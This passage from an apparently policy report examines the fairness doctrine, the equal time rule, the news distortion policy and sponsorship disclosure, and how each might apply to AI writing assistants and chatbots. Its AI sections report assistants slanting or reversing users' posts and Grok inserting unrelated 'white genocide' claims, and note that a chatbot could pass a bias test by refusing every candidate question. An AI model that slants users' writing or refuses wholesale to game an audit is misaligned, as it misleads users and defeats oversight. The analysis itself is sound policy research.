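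Republicans used the same tactic a few years later. Starting in 1970, Nixon's aide Charles Colson called the head of CBS about once a month to complain about coverage, and the White House discussed challenging the licences of unfriendly stations. In 1973, after a meeting at the White House, CBS announced that it would no longer broadcast analysis immediately after presidential speeches. Its chairman denied giving in to pressure, and the network reversed the policy within months.

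### Cigarette advertising and the anti-smoking spots

Cigarette advertising provides the best evidence that requiring stations to air replies can change how people behave. In 1966 John Banzhaf, a lawyer, asked the New York television station WCBS for time to answer its cigarette commercials, and the station refused. The FCC ruled in 1967 that every station carrying such commercials had to give significant time, though not equal time, to the case against smoking. The appeals court upheld the ruling the following year in *Banzhaf v. FCC*. The judges considered "the public interest" too vague a basis by itself and relied on the danger to health. The FCC's ruling was also an exception to Samples and Matzko's claim that the agency enforced its strengthened rules in the 1960s only against stations airing conservative programmes.

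Health charities supplied the antismoking spots, and stations ran them in large numbers until Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television took effect at the start of 1971. By official estimates, US consumption fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to about 3,990 in 1970, a drop of 7%. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to air replies to them and ran far fewer of the spots. Consumption then rose to about 4,150 by 1973. The simplest explanation is that the spots had discouraged more smoking than the commercials encouraged.

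Other explanations are possible. Cigarette taxes rose in many states during these years, packets had carried a warning since 1966, and people were still absorbing the government's 1964 report on smoking and health. The rule applied to the whole country at once, so researchers have no group of similar Americans who saw the commercials without the replies. The case was also unusually well suited to a duty to present both sides, since it involved one kind of product, strong evidence of harm and professionally made spots that viewers saw repeatedly. The FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising in 1974.

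A right of reply can also help the side with the weaker evidence. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (2020), the media scholar Philip Napoli points out that tobacco companies could invoke the doctrine against news reports that smoking caused cancer. He thinks the doctrine's main flaw is that it pushed journalists to present falsehood alongside truth.

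### The chilling argument and the end of the doctrine

Critics had long warned that the doctrine would reduce coverage of the issues it was meant to promote. The duty to present contrasting views applied only when a station covered a controversial issue, and it could cost the station free airtime and legal fees. Stations were also supposed to cover important issues, but the FCC gave them wide discretion over how to do so. The cheapest way to comply was therefore to broadcast the minimum on controversial issues.

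After an inquiry into this "chilling effect", the FCC concluded in 1985 that the doctrine did discourage controversial programming and no longer served the public interest. It also argued that the growing number of stations and other outlets gave the public enough variety. Much of its evidence was testimony from broadcasters. The CBS anchorman Dan Rather recalled that his colleagues at a Houston radio station used to discuss how the FCC might react to a report, while staff at the newspaper that owned the station did not worry about the agency. In a more concrete example, supporters of a California referendum measure on bottle recycling wired 500 stations to demand free time if the stations ran the drinks industry's advertisements, and two-thirds of the stations refused to run them.

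Broadcasters had an interest in getting rid of the rule, so their testimony deserves some caution. However, Rowan quotes the manager of a prosperous television station who said he liked the doctrine because a documented record of compliance helped to protect his licence from challengers. His support does little to justify the doctrine, since a station could build such a record with very little controversial programming. Stations almost never lost under the rule, but Rowan explains that they might still fear it because losing the licence meant losing the business, and answering even a weak complaint took time and lawyers.

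The FCC hesitated to drop the doctrine because a 1959 amendment to the Communications Act seemed to have written it into law. It did so in August 1987. Congress tried to restore the doctrine by statute that year, but President Reagan vetoed the bill. The personal-attack and political-editorial rules survived until 2000, when the appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal them.

Hazlett and Sosa used the repeal to test the argument that the doctrine chilled speech, counting radio stations by their main formats from 1975 to 1995. News, talk and public affairs rose from 4.3% of AM formats in 1975 to 6.7% in 1987, then to 27.6% by 1995. An earlier deregulation in 1981, which removed guidelines on how much informational programming stations should carry, had made little difference. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Hazlett and Sosa describe the prospect of having to give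 away reply time as a tax on controversial speech.

AM radio had other reasons to turn to talk. FM stations offered better sound for music, overtook AM in audience share in 1979 and doubled in number between 1975 and 1995. AM stations needed programming that did not depend on sound quality, and satellite syndication gave them cheap national programmes, including Rush Limbaugh's from 1988. The FM figures support this explanation, because the FCC lifted the doctrine from both bands on the same day but the share of informational formats on FM rose only from 4.6% to 7.4% over the twenty years. However, FM had been taking AM's music audience for more than a decade before 1987, and talk surged only after the repeal that year. Repeal probably removed an obstacle to a change that competition and syndication were already encouraging.

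The format counts also measure only the amount of talk, not whether listeners heard more than one side. According to the Pew Research Center, some observers believe that a station could not have built its schedule solely for conservatives under the doctrine. If so, repeal may have increased the amount of political argument while making individual stations less balanced. Repeal's effect on voters is even less certain. Pienkny notes in a working paper that rigorous evidence on the influence of hosts such as Limbaugh remains limited.

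The argument has since extended beyond broadcasting. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has compared "viewpoint diversity" requirements, such as those the US government has tried to impose on universities, to a new fairness doctrine. Under these requirements too, officials would have to decide which viewpoints were missing, and an institution could reduce its legal risk by avoiding contested subjects.

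### Britain's due impartiality rule

British broadcasters still have a duty of balance. The Communications Act 2003 requires the regulator, Ofcom, to keep a code on due impartiality, which every licensed channel must follow. "Due" means that the degree of balance depends on the subject and the type of programme. News must be duly accurate and impartial. On major political controversies, channels must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give each due weight, either in the same programme or in clearly linked ones. Ofcom can therefore find a breach without anyone first monitoring a station's whole output for months, and it can impose fines.

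The news channel GB News has tested the system more than any other broadcaster in recent years. In February 2024 it showed *People's Forum: The Prime Minister*, in which Rishi Sunak took questions from a studio audience. Ofcom decided that Sunak had been given a mostly uncontested platform in the months before a general election. It fined the channel £100,000 that October and ordered it to broadcast a summary of the findings. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that the High Court upheld the fine on 4 December 2026, almost three years after the broadcast, and that the channel was considering an appeal.

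Ofcom lost an earlier case over who may present the news. Its code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes, except in special circumstances. It had found GB News in breach because Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a member of parliament, used his current affairs show to read out a court verdict against Donald Trump and interview a correspondent about murders in Nottingham. Press Gazette reported that the judge held the show was plainly current affairs and so fell outside the ban. The High Court quashed two of Ofcom's decisions in February 2025. Ofcom withdrew three more the following month and dropped five other investigations.

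Ofcom's *Politicians presenting news* (May 2025) proposed extending the ban to news in any type of programme. According to the law firm Wiggin, broadcasters objected that this would in practice stop politicians from presenting anything. In October 2025 Ofcom kept the rule and changed the guidance instead. If a politician presents news in a non-news programme, Ofcom will now consider the presenter's status, the subject of the story and any position the presenter has taken on it.

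Ofcom's treatment of a GB News interview with Trump shows how much can depend on what surrounds a statement. Trump's claims went unchallenged in the interview, which GB News first broadcast in November 2025. Ofcom decided not to investigate that broadcast because a studio panel had offered other views, The New World reported in a critical article. GB News repeated the interview twelve hours later in a different programme, and Echo Live's *Ofcom to investigate GB News over Donald Trump interview* reported that Ofcom had opened an investigation into that showing.

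Critics in Britain mostly complain that Ofcom is too lenient. Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, also reported that ministers were considering action on MPs who work as presenters. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, argues that the regulator misunderstands the law. He recounts that its new chair responded to such criticism in parliament by suggesting that two of the critics set up "a left-wing version of GB News". The remark resembles the FCC's argument in 1985 that a variety of outlets could replace balance within each one. British law, however, still requires due impartiality from each channel.

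### Applying a balance duty to AI editing

Regulators would first have to decide where the balance has to appear. If every edited post had to contain both sides, a user who asked for help with an argument for gun control would get back an argument against it as well. The edit would fail the test of fidelity, and few people would publish it. The fairness doctrine suggests a better approach, because the FCC applied it to a station's programming as a whole. The equivalent for a writing assistant is all its edits on a topic. The company would have to treat posts from each side alike, and an agency could check this by measuring directional bias. That measure would be more informative than the FCC's count of seconds, although a model that exaggerated both sides equally would still pass.

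Somebody would also have to decide which topics the duty covers. The FCC mostly accepted the broadcaster's own judgement, even when a station denied that monopoly in the grain and beef industries was a controversial issue of public importance. An AI company with the same freedom could exclude the topics it handles worst. A regulator could publish a list instead, and the 13 topics in the editing tests would be a reasonable start. But the list would need frequent updates, and whoever controlled it would control where the duty applied. Democrats and Republicans both used the doctrine, which suggests that whoever controlled the list would face political pressure.

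Deciding whose views count is harder for some features than for others. If an assistant that edits a person's own post only has to preserve the writer's position, nobody needs to list which opinions are legitimate. X's "Explain this post" button is closer to broadcasting, since Grok adds its own claims for other people to read. A rule could require those claims to include significant opposing views, which seems workable for a post about the morality of abortion. But the same rule would attach a falsehood to an accurate post about whether the climate is warming, which is Napoli's objection to the doctrine. Britain's idea of "due" weight avoids automatically treating all views equally, but a regulator would have to judge how much weight each claim deserved across millions of posts.

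Complaints from users would be a poor way to enforce any of this. Napoli observes that each person's social media feed is in effect a separate newscast. An edit is even more private, because often only the writer sees both versions. The writer can object that one edit changed the meaning but cannot show that the tool treats the other side differently. Someone arguing from the opposite side has even less evidence. Under the FCC's rules, both complaints would have failed because neither person could provide evidence about the tool's overall output.

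Testing could replace complaints. A regulator or researcher can submit thousands of matched posts to an assistant in a day, whereas checking a radio station meant listening to it for weeks. Testers would need access to the product as users have it, including hidden instructions and any personal settings, and would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed. They should also publish how they chose the posts, because a campaign group could otherwise pick examples that made a tool look biased, much as the Democrats picked their targets in 1964.

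The doctrine's remedy would also be hard to apply to AI writing assistants. KKHI could broadcast replies to much the same audience that had heard the original advertisements. The maker of a writing assistant cannot easily reach everyone who read a slanted post under a friend's name, and would mostly have to correct the tool for the future. It might find it cheaper to switch the tool off for political subjects. Broadcasters had a duty to cover controversial issues, though the FCC enforced it weakly, and the maker of a writing assistant has no such duty.

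## Equal airtime for political candidates

The equal time rule for candidates is older and narrower than the fairness doctrine, and it is still in force. Congress wrote it into the Radio Act of 1927 and repeated it in Section 315(a) of the Communications Act in 1934. Because the rule gives rights to candidates rather than to points of view, the FCC avoids most of the judgements that made the fairness doctrine hard to enforce.

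### From an appearance to a reply

The rule protects only legally qualified candidates, who must have publicly announced a run, be eligible for the office and, usually, have qualified for the ballot. Well-known politicians can fall outside this definition. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, appeared on Stephen Colbert's *Late Show* after announcing that he would seek re-election, but he had not yet qualified for the ballot, so his rivals had no claim to airtime (Columbus, 2026, *Brendan Carr Has a Point About the Equal Time Rule*).

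The candidate must also "use" the station, and almost any appearance outside the news counts. Daniel Suhr, in *The FCC's Public Notice on "Bona Fide News"*, cites the agency's 1978 guide, under which a comedian who ran for office would trigger the rule by appearing in a comedy programme. A station that gives a candidate free time must record it in a public online file as soon as possible. Rivals for the same office can then ask for equal time, which the FCC (2026) interprets as the same amount of free time in a slot with a similar potential audience. The rival's appearance can air on a different programme, and the station may not censor it.

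The last *Saturday Night Live* before the 2024 presidential election included a short sketch with Kamala Harris. The Trump campaign asked for time, and NBC stations showed two one-minute Trump commercials for free the next day. Nobody had to decide whether the sketch flattered Harris or whether the commercials answered it, whereas the motorcyclists' fairness complaint against CBS had depended on judgements of that kind.

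The rule is simple partly because it excludes so much. A station can argue for a tax cut every night and have no obligation under Section 315 as long as no candidate appears. Cable channels, streaming services, podcasts and social media are exempt too. Columbus cites an estimate that about 80% of television viewing falls outside the rule.

### What counts as bona fide news

The rule, applied literally, threatened ordinary election coverage. An FCC decision would have required stations to offer comparable time whenever a news programme showed footage of a candidate, and the president of NBC warned that political coverage in 1960 would face "a major curtailment". In 1959 Congress exempted appearances in bona fide newscasts and news interviews, documentaries where the candidate is incidental to the subject, and on-the-spot coverage of news events such as party conventions.

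To decide whether a programme is a bona fide news interview, the FCC asks whether it is regularly scheduled and whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, both of which are easy to check. The agency also asks whether the producers choose guests, content and format for their newsworthiness rather than to help or harm a candidate. Officials then have to infer why a producer invited someone, which gives them back some of the discretion that counting appearances had removed.

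The FCC has used that discretion in different ways. In 1960 it refused to exempt John F. Kennedy's appearance on Jack Paar's *Tonight Show* because the show was a variety programme. FCC staff turned down the talk show *Donahue* in 1980, but the agency exempted it in 1984, during a general move toward deregulation. Jerry Springer's show and Howard Stern's radio programme later qualified. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *All things not so equal*, by the time of the Stern ruling an FCC official thought it was no longer clear which shows the rule still affected.

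The broadest reading came in 2006, after Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, appeared on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* a month before an election. His Democratic opponent, Phil Angelides, demanded equal time. FCC staff rejected the complaint, reasoning that Leno could have found a film star turned governor interesting without wanting him to win. Janow (2012) concluded that the rule "lacks teeth".

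### The FCC's notice of January 2026

On 21 January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau warned television stations not to rely on the Leno decision, which it said covered only that programme. The Bureau said the agency had no evidence that interviews on any current daytime or late-night talk show would qualify for an exemption, and that a programme with partisan motives would not qualify. Stations that wanted certainty could ask for a ruling. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) describes the notice as the end of a presumption that such shows were exempt.

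The agency's main reason was that broadcasters use a valuable public resource, the airwaves, and should not put "their thumbs on the scale" for a candidate. It added that Congress had included the words "bona fide" because it feared that stations would stretch the exemptions for political ends. Suhr, who runs the law firm Center for American Rights, argues that a looser reading of the exemptions would leave the rule with little effect. He thinks the notice restored the FCC's approach from 1960 to 1980. He admits that the agency's rulings have been inconsistent, and that broadcasters claim the exemption for the interview with the candidate, not for the whole show.

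The guest lists partly support this argument. Columbus found that Colbert had hosted current or former candidates 30 times in 2025 and early 2026, and that 29 of those guests were Democrats. The other was Adam Kinzinger, a Republican who had endorsed Harris. On ABC's daytime talk show *The View* the count was 31 to 4. But these figures are only indirect evidence of motive, because they include people who weren't running for anything at the time and don't show who turned down an invitation. Columbus, who held political posts in the Obama administration, calls FCC chairman Brendan Carr a partisan actor but thinks he has applied the precedents correctly.

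Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, objected that the commissioners had never voted to change the established policy. In a petition that Protect Democracy (2026) later published, ABC argued more broadly that officials cannot judge newsworthiness without bringing in their own values, and warned that the next administration's FCC might judge it differently.

Critics also asked why the notice covered only television, when conservatives dominate talk radio. ABC listed Texas stations that had carried Mark Levin's interview with Dan Patrick and Glenn Beck's with Chip Roy in February 2026. Both guests were Republican candidates, and ABC found no record of either appearance in the stations' public files. The FCC had announced no investigation of those stations, and ABC did not want one. Carr said that television programmers had misread the precedents and that "we haven't seen the same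 issues on the radio side", though he said the rule applied to both.

Techdirt's *Brendan Carr Can't Explain Why 'Equal Time' Rule Doesn't Apply* (2026) reports that Gigi Sohn, a former adviser to a Democratic FCC chairman, called Carr's explanation "a bunch of nonsense". Mills and Suhr (2026) point out in *Amicus Brief of the Center for American Rights* that Sohn had also written that the notice "restated the law and the agency's precedent". Her two comments are compatible because an agency can read a rule correctly and still enforce it selectively.

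### How broadcasters responded

Programmes began to avoid candidates before the FCC had ruled against any programme. On 16 February Colbert told viewers that CBS had stopped him from showing an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. CBS replied that it had only warned him about the rule and suggested ways to give Talarico's rivals time. The interview drew more than 9.4 million views on YouTube, according to TV Tech's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to 'Chill Critical Protected Speech'*.

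Talarico had already appeared on *The View* on 2 February, and Carr soon confirmed that the FCC was investigating the show. Tani (2026) reported in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show had booked fewer candidates since February. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reported that it stopped hosting them altogether in the months before the November elections. Jimmy Kimmel's interview with Talarico ran on YouTube instead of ABC.

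These are specific decisions by named programmes, so they are firmer evidence of a chilling effect than most of the broadcasters' testimony about the fairness doctrine. The equal time rule may not be the only cause, because ABC was also under pressure over its licences. There is no sign that the lost airtime decided the Texas race. Talarico won, and the publicity may have helped him.

ABC petitioned the FCC on 7 May to confirm that *The View* is exempt, relying on a 2002 letter from FCC staff that exempted it. Mills and Suhr dismiss the letter as a single page without reasoning, and argue that the show has become far more political since the journalist Barbara Walters led it. Later in May the FCC (2026) asked for public comments on the petition, including on whether Section 315 is constitutional. The FCC does not appear to have ruled by early December.

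### ABC's lawsuit over its licences

ABC's court case concerns its licences, not the exemption for *The View*. In April 2026 the FCC ordered the network's eight stations to apply for licence renewal more than two years early. It cited possible employment discrimination in the diversity programmes of ABC's owner, Disney. The agency had not used this power for more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). ABC and Disney sued in August, alleging retaliation for broadcasts that the Trump administration disliked.

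PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026) reports that ABC's lawyer compared the review to a looming execution by guillotine at a hearing on 6 October. Mills and Suhr had argued in their brief that ABC faced no immediate harm, because any refusal to renew would be on hold until the courts had reviewed it. Judge Loren AliKhan disagreed and blocked the review with a preliminary injunction on 25 November, finding that the proceedings alone could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences.

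"This is not a close case," the judge wrote. But Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that she refused to also ban informal pressure, because ABC had not specified which future threats it meant. Butts (2026) reported in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* that Carr has said the FCC will appeal.

The injunction does not settle whether *The View* is exempt. The agency that enforces the rule also decides whether broadcasters keep their licences. As under the fairness doctrine, they may fear that power more than the rule's ordinary remedy, which is a few minutes of airtime.

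### Comparing an AI system's treatment of rivals

Even if Section 315 extended to AI systems, there would be no airtime to count, because a chatbot that describes a candidate, or a tool that summarises a speech, does not put the candidate on air. The law's comparison between rivals for the same office could still be useful for testing. A tester could send an AI system requests that differ only in the candidate's name. Election officials publish the names on the ballot, so the tester would not have to decide which opinions deserve a hearing.

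Suppose two women, Rivera and Holt, are running for governor. A tester writes 200 posts such as "I'm leaning toward Rivera because of her work on schools, but I worry about what her plans would cost". The tester copies each post with Holt's name in place of Rivera's and asks a writing assistant to improve all 400. A scoring program then rates how favourable each text is to its candidate, from 0 to 1, with the names hidden so they cannot affect the score.

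The two original posts in each pair get the same score, and the average is 0.55. The assistant's edits raise the average to 0.63 for posts about Rivera and 0.57 for posts about Holt, so the directional bias is +0.08 for Rivera and +0.02 for Holt. The difference of 0.06 measures how much better the assistant treats Rivera, because the subtraction removes any general tendency to make prose more upbeat.

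The tester also needs to check whether chance could explain the gap. If the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2/√200, or about 0.014. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.03 to 0.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Refusals would be even easier to compare, because the tester could count them without a scoring program. For example, the assistant might edit every post about Rivera but decline 30 of those about Holt.

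The test would miss slant on issues. If Rivera supports gun control and Holt opposes it, an assistant that shifts every post toward gun control helps Rivera without naming her. The test would also pass an assistant that turned mild support for either woman into devotion. It would not detect when a chatbot leaves out minor candidates after a user asks who is running, although a tester could count those omissions separately.

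Chatbots that supply their own facts are harder to test this way. If a court had convicted Holt of fraud, an accurate answer about her would be less favourable than one about Rivera, and a rule requiring equal scores would penalise accuracy. Somebody would have to decide how much of the gap the facts justified, and that judgement would be as open to political pressure as the FCC's view of what makes a guest newsworthy. A company could avoid the problem and pass the test with a gap of zero by having its chatbot refuse every question about candidates, much as *The View* stopped inviting them.

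## The ban on deliberate distortion of news

The FCC's policy against news distortion comes closest of any American broadcast rule to addressing slant introduced by editing. A news distortion complaint alleges that a station deliberately falsified what it reported, whereas fairness doctrine complaints were about opinions a station had left out. In its 1949 report on editorialising, the FCC called slanting the news an abuse of a public trust, but it did little about the practice until a series of disputes over CBS programmes around 1970.

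### The CBS disputes

In November 1967, CBS's Chicago station showed "Pot Party at a University". The FCC held a hearing in Chicago on allegations that the station had staged the party for its camera crew. The next dispute concerned *Hunger in America*, in which CBS showed a baby that it said was malnourished but that had a different illness, as Wright (1985) recounts in the appeals court opinion *Galloway v. Federal Communications Commission*. In its 1969 ruling, the FCC called slanting the news "a most heinous act against the public interest". It added that no government agency could authenticate the news, or should try to.

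The 1971 CBS documentary *The Selling of the Pentagon* directly raised the question of editing. The reporter Roger Mudd asked Daniel Henkin, a Defense Department official, about the purpose of displaying military equipment at state fairs. Henkin said the displays informed the public and might help recruiting. CBS kept his first sentence, cut the rest, and added part of his answer to a later question. Viewers saw one continuous reply in which Henkin brought up the armed forces' drug and racial problems.

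The chairmen of two House committees complained to the FCC. Replying for the agency, its chairman criticised CBS for failing to address the splicing but declined to investigate (Burch, 1971). The commissioners could imagine intervening if a broadcaster replaced a speaker's "no" with a "yes" given to a different question. If they intervened in less blatant cases, they thought they would have to rule on every disputed cut, which would be "a remedy far worse than the disease".

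### What a complainant has to show

These rulings produced a test with four elements. The distortion must be deliberate, so a mistake or a questionable editorial choice is not enough. The complainant needs extrinsic evidence (evidence from outside the broadcast), such as instructions from managers, outtakes (unused footage) or signs of bribery. The distortion must concern a significant event, not a minor detail. Finally, the station's licence is at risk only if its owners, top managers or news managers were involved. If junior staff acted alone, the FCC usually leaves the station to deal with it.

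*Galloway* shows how much editing this test allows. For a *60 Minutes* report on insurance fraud, Dan Rather asked a lawyer whether someone could make a quarter or half a million dollars a year from such cases. The lawyer talked about the risks and concluded that it wasn't worth it. Asked again off camera, he said "Quite easily." CBS broadcast, as his answer, a shot of him saying "Yes" to a different question. Wright accepted that this might be distortion but held that it was not significant, because the lawyer's real answer had also been affirmative. CBS had also filmed at least two takes of a woman confessing to fraud. The court considered the scene staged but found no breach, because she really had taken part in the fraud.

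### Eight findings in fifty years

Raphael (2001), in *The FCC's broadcast news distortion rules*, was the first to analyse the agency's decisions quantitatively, and called the policy "largely symbolic". Using his count and a later one, Chong, Duggan and colleagues (2025), in *Comments of Former Commissioners*, report eight findings of distortion between 1969 and 2019, only one of them after 1985. In that case the FCC sent NBC a letter of admonishment for staging an explosion in a report on unsafe petrol tanks in General Motors trucks.

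CBS and ABC received similar letters for staged or invented material. The FCC gave two other broadcasters short-term renewals before renewing their licences in full. One of them had made up suburban weather reports. Three more broadcasters lost licences, but each had committed other serious offences. One of the three had staged the kidnapping of a disc jockey and reported it as news.

The owner of Star Stations, which lost its licences in 1975, had slanted news broadcasts to favour one election candidate over another, although Chong and colleagues say that none of the eight cases concerned a broadcaster's editorial discretion. The case is the closest precedent for designed slant, but a weak one for punishing slant alone, because the owner had also run fraudulent contests and used his stations to make improper campaign contributions.

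So few findings could mean that stations rarely distort the news or that complainants can rarely prove it. Raphael blames the FCC's demands for evidence, its shifting definition of news and its sometimes arbitrary reasoning.

### Serafyn and the problem of intent

Intent is the hardest element to prove, because the station usually holds the evidence. Alexander Serafyn, an American of Ukrainian ancestry, objected to CBS's application for two station licences because of a 1994 *60 Minutes* report on antisemitism in Ukraine. The programme had translated "zhyd" as an antisemitic slur, though the appeals court took the word to mean simply "Jew". It had also added the sound of marching boots to film of Ukrainian scouts walking to church. The FCC rejected the objection without a hearing because Serafyn had not shown that CBS intended to distort the news.

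The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in *Serafyn v. Federal Communications Commission* (Ginsburg, 1998). To get a hearing, a complainant need only raise a substantial question about intent, not prove it, and the FCC must weigh all the evidence together. The commission had ignored a published remark by the *60 Minutes* reporter Mike Wallace: "You don't like to baldly lie, but I have." The judges thought Wallace and the programme's executive producer probably counted as news management, so their remarks could be evidence of CBS's policy.

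The court also held that an obvious or egregious error can itself suggest intent. Ginsburg compared translating to cutting a long interview and suggested that turning "Jew" into a slur might be as blatant as turning "no" into "yes". If CBS had not checked such an inflammatory word, the FCC could consider that too.

Levi (2000) argues in *Reporting the Official Truth* that this part of the ruling is dangerous. Levi, a law professor who once worked in CBS's legal department, denies that the translation was an obvious error, since the word's meaning depends on history and context. Officials who infer intent from errors must first decide what the truth is, often on the most disputed subjects. The two sides settled in 1999, and the FCC made no finding of distortion in the next twenty years, so the court's looser standard has been tested little in practice.

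### The Harris interview

In October 2024 *60 Minutes* interviewed Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, CBS showed different parts of her answer to the same question in a preview on *Face the Nation* and in the full programme the next day. Donald Trump sued, alleging that CBS had "doctored" the interview to help her. The Center for American Rights, Suhr's law firm, complained to the FCC and asked it to have the full transcript released.

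FCC staff dismissed the complaint on 16 January 2025, along with cases against ABC, NBC and Fox stations. Six days later, with Trump back in office and Carr as chairman, the agency revived all but the Fox case. That case differed somewhat because it concerned statements on a cable channel with the same owner, but the FCC did not explain why it treated the case differently.

The agency then obtained the transcript and footage from CBS. Carr had said in October that releasing the transcript would "inoculate" the network against the complaint, but the FCC kept the case open and invited public comments. The complaint looks weak under the agency's precedents. Both excerpts CBS used came from a real answer to the question viewers heard. In *Galloway*, the network had used an answer to a different question and still had not broken the policy. Free Press, an advocacy group, added that nothing showed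 CBS's management had dictated the edit.

CBS had another reason to worry, because its parent company, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval to merge with Skydance. The Center for American Rights had repeated its allegations in a separate complaint that asked the FCC to put conditions on the merger. In July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit, which it said was unrelated to the merger. The FCC approved the deal later that month, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. The distortion case was still open in November. Paramount's motives are hard to establish from outside, but the FCC had secured a promise about CBS's news coverage without finding that CBS had distorted the news.

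### The campaign for repeal

In November 2025, seven former FCC commissioners, five of them Republicans, and former senior officials asked the agency to abolish the policy. In *Petition for Special Relief*, Barrett, Chong and colleagues (2025) argue that the government has no business correcting bias. They also consider the policy broader than the fairness doctrine, because distortion complaints can concern any news item and stations cannot escape them by avoiding controversial issues.

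The petitioners would keep only the FCC's 1992 rule on hoaxes, which covers knowingly false reports of crimes or catastrophes if the reports cause substantial public harm. That rule does not cover an owner who secretly orders news slanted toward a candidate, as happened at Star Stations. Judging by the record, this gap in coverage would be small.

Carr publicly answered the petition with "How about no". FCC staff dismissed it in June 2026, saying the agency's rules did not provide for that type of filing. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Gomez on Media Bureau Summary Dismissal of Petition*, objected that only final decisions of the full commission can be challenged in court, so a staff letter keeps the policy out of court. Coats (2026), in *DC Circuit Won't Force FCC Action on News Distortion Policy*, reported in September that the appeals court had declined to intervene because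 the petitioners had other remedies. They can still ask the full commission to review the dismissal.

The policy therefore remains in force, but the FCC has described it in two very different ways. In its *Opposition of Federal Communications Commission to Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026), the FCC told the court that the policy applies only when news staff deliberately portray a significant event that did not happen. But Carr had earlier threatened ABC with the policy over Jimmy Kimmel's jokes. In October 2026, after news that a firm called Wedgewood Polls had fabricated election polls, he warned stations of legal action for airing fake polls.

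TechFreedom's *"Fake Polls," News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment* (2026), an open letter to Carr, replied that nothing suggested any broadcaster's leaders had known the polls were false. The ban covers only deliberate distortion, so a station fooled by a pollster has not violated it.

### Applying the four elements to AI editing

The policy binds only licensed stations and covers only news, so Congress would have to pass a new law to apply a similar test to AI companies. Unintended slant would not count as deliberate distortion under that test, however large the measured shift, because nobody chose it. Inferring intent from egregious errors, as in *Serafyn*, would rarely help prove otherwise. At CBS, a person chose the slur, and colleagues had a chance to catch it before broadcast. When a model turned a climate sceptic's joke into an appeal for climate action, it reversed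 the writer's meaning as completely as swapping "no" for "yes", but no editor at the developer had approved the change.

Some of the evidence would be easier to get than in broadcasting. The writer already has the original draft, which is the equivalent of an outtake, whereas Galloway obtained CBS's unused footage only by suing for libel. But a draft can show what was changed without showing why. The FCC had the full Henkin transcript in 1971 and still declined to act.

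A prompt is better evidence of purpose. In the audit of X's "Explain this post" button, most of the pro-life lean came from one published guideline. That guideline is a written instruction from the company, the kind of extrinsic evidence the FCC asks for. But X could say that it wanted less conventional answers and had not foreseen the lean. Under *Serafyn*, the guideline and the measured lean might be enough to open an inquiry, but given the FCC's record, they would probably not lead to a finding of distortion. A written order to favour pro-life posts would establish that purpose, but a company that wanted that result could avoid putting the order in writing.

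X's position would be harder to defend if it read the audit and still kept the guideline. In a 1981 case about a radio station's fake contests, the FCC implicitly inferred an intent to mislead from the station's admission that it knew its news broadcast was false. That precedent is the best argument for applying the ban to a company that discovers a slant and leaves it in place. The argument is still a stretch, because a company can know that its system leans on average without knowing that a particular statement is false. A new law could treat failure to correct a known slant within a fixed time as intent. Unless the law also required testing, companies could reduce their legal risk by not checking for slant.

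The requirement of a significant distortion creates another gap, because it would exclude most slant. Every claim that Grok attaches to a post could be true, and the selection could still favour one side. In *Galloway*, the court excused edits that left the basic facts intact. By the same reasoning, the ban would probably not cover an assistant that turned a writer's cautious support for AI in schools into enthusiasm, but it would cover one that reversed the writer's position.

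Management's involvement might be easier to show at an AI platform than in a newsroom. One reporter can slant one story without the editor's knowledge, but a platform's prompt affects every answer, and somebody normally approves it. The law could treat the people who approve prompts and model releases as management, whatever their job titles. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by blaming an employee. In May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, its developer xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. If such an explanation were true, a regulator following the FCC's approach would mostly leave the company to investigate itself.

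X published its prompt, but a regulator would often have to demand prompts, internal messages and test results from companies that keep them secret. The CBS case shows how an agency could misuse that power. The FCC obtained the Harris transcript while the president was suing over the same interview, and Chong and colleagues point out that this gave his side the material long before the lawsuit would have. The FCC required proof of intent to keep itself out of editorial decisions, yet a serious search for intent would require officials to examine a company's internal discussions of those decisions. An agency that measured only outputs would not need those documents, but it could not reliably tell deliberate slant from unintended slant.

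## Rules against undisclosed advertising

Rules against undisclosed advertising all take roughly the same approach. When someone gives money or another benefit in return for a message and the audience cannot tell, the people responsible must clearly disclose the exchange, but they don't have to present the other side. An agency that suspects a violation looks for a payment, which usually leaves better evidence than a motive does.

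### Sponsors and payola in broadcasting

Under Section 317 of the Communications Act, a station that receives something of value for broadcasting an item must tell its audience, during the broadcast, who paid. The U.S. Code's *Announcement of payment for broadcast* counts services and indirect payments as well as money. It lets stations use ordinary free material, such as a new record, without an announcement unless the supplier wants a plug in return. The rule is stricter for political and controversial programmes. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §317*, the FCC can require an announcement when somebody supplied a script, recording or performer free or cheaply to get the programme on air.

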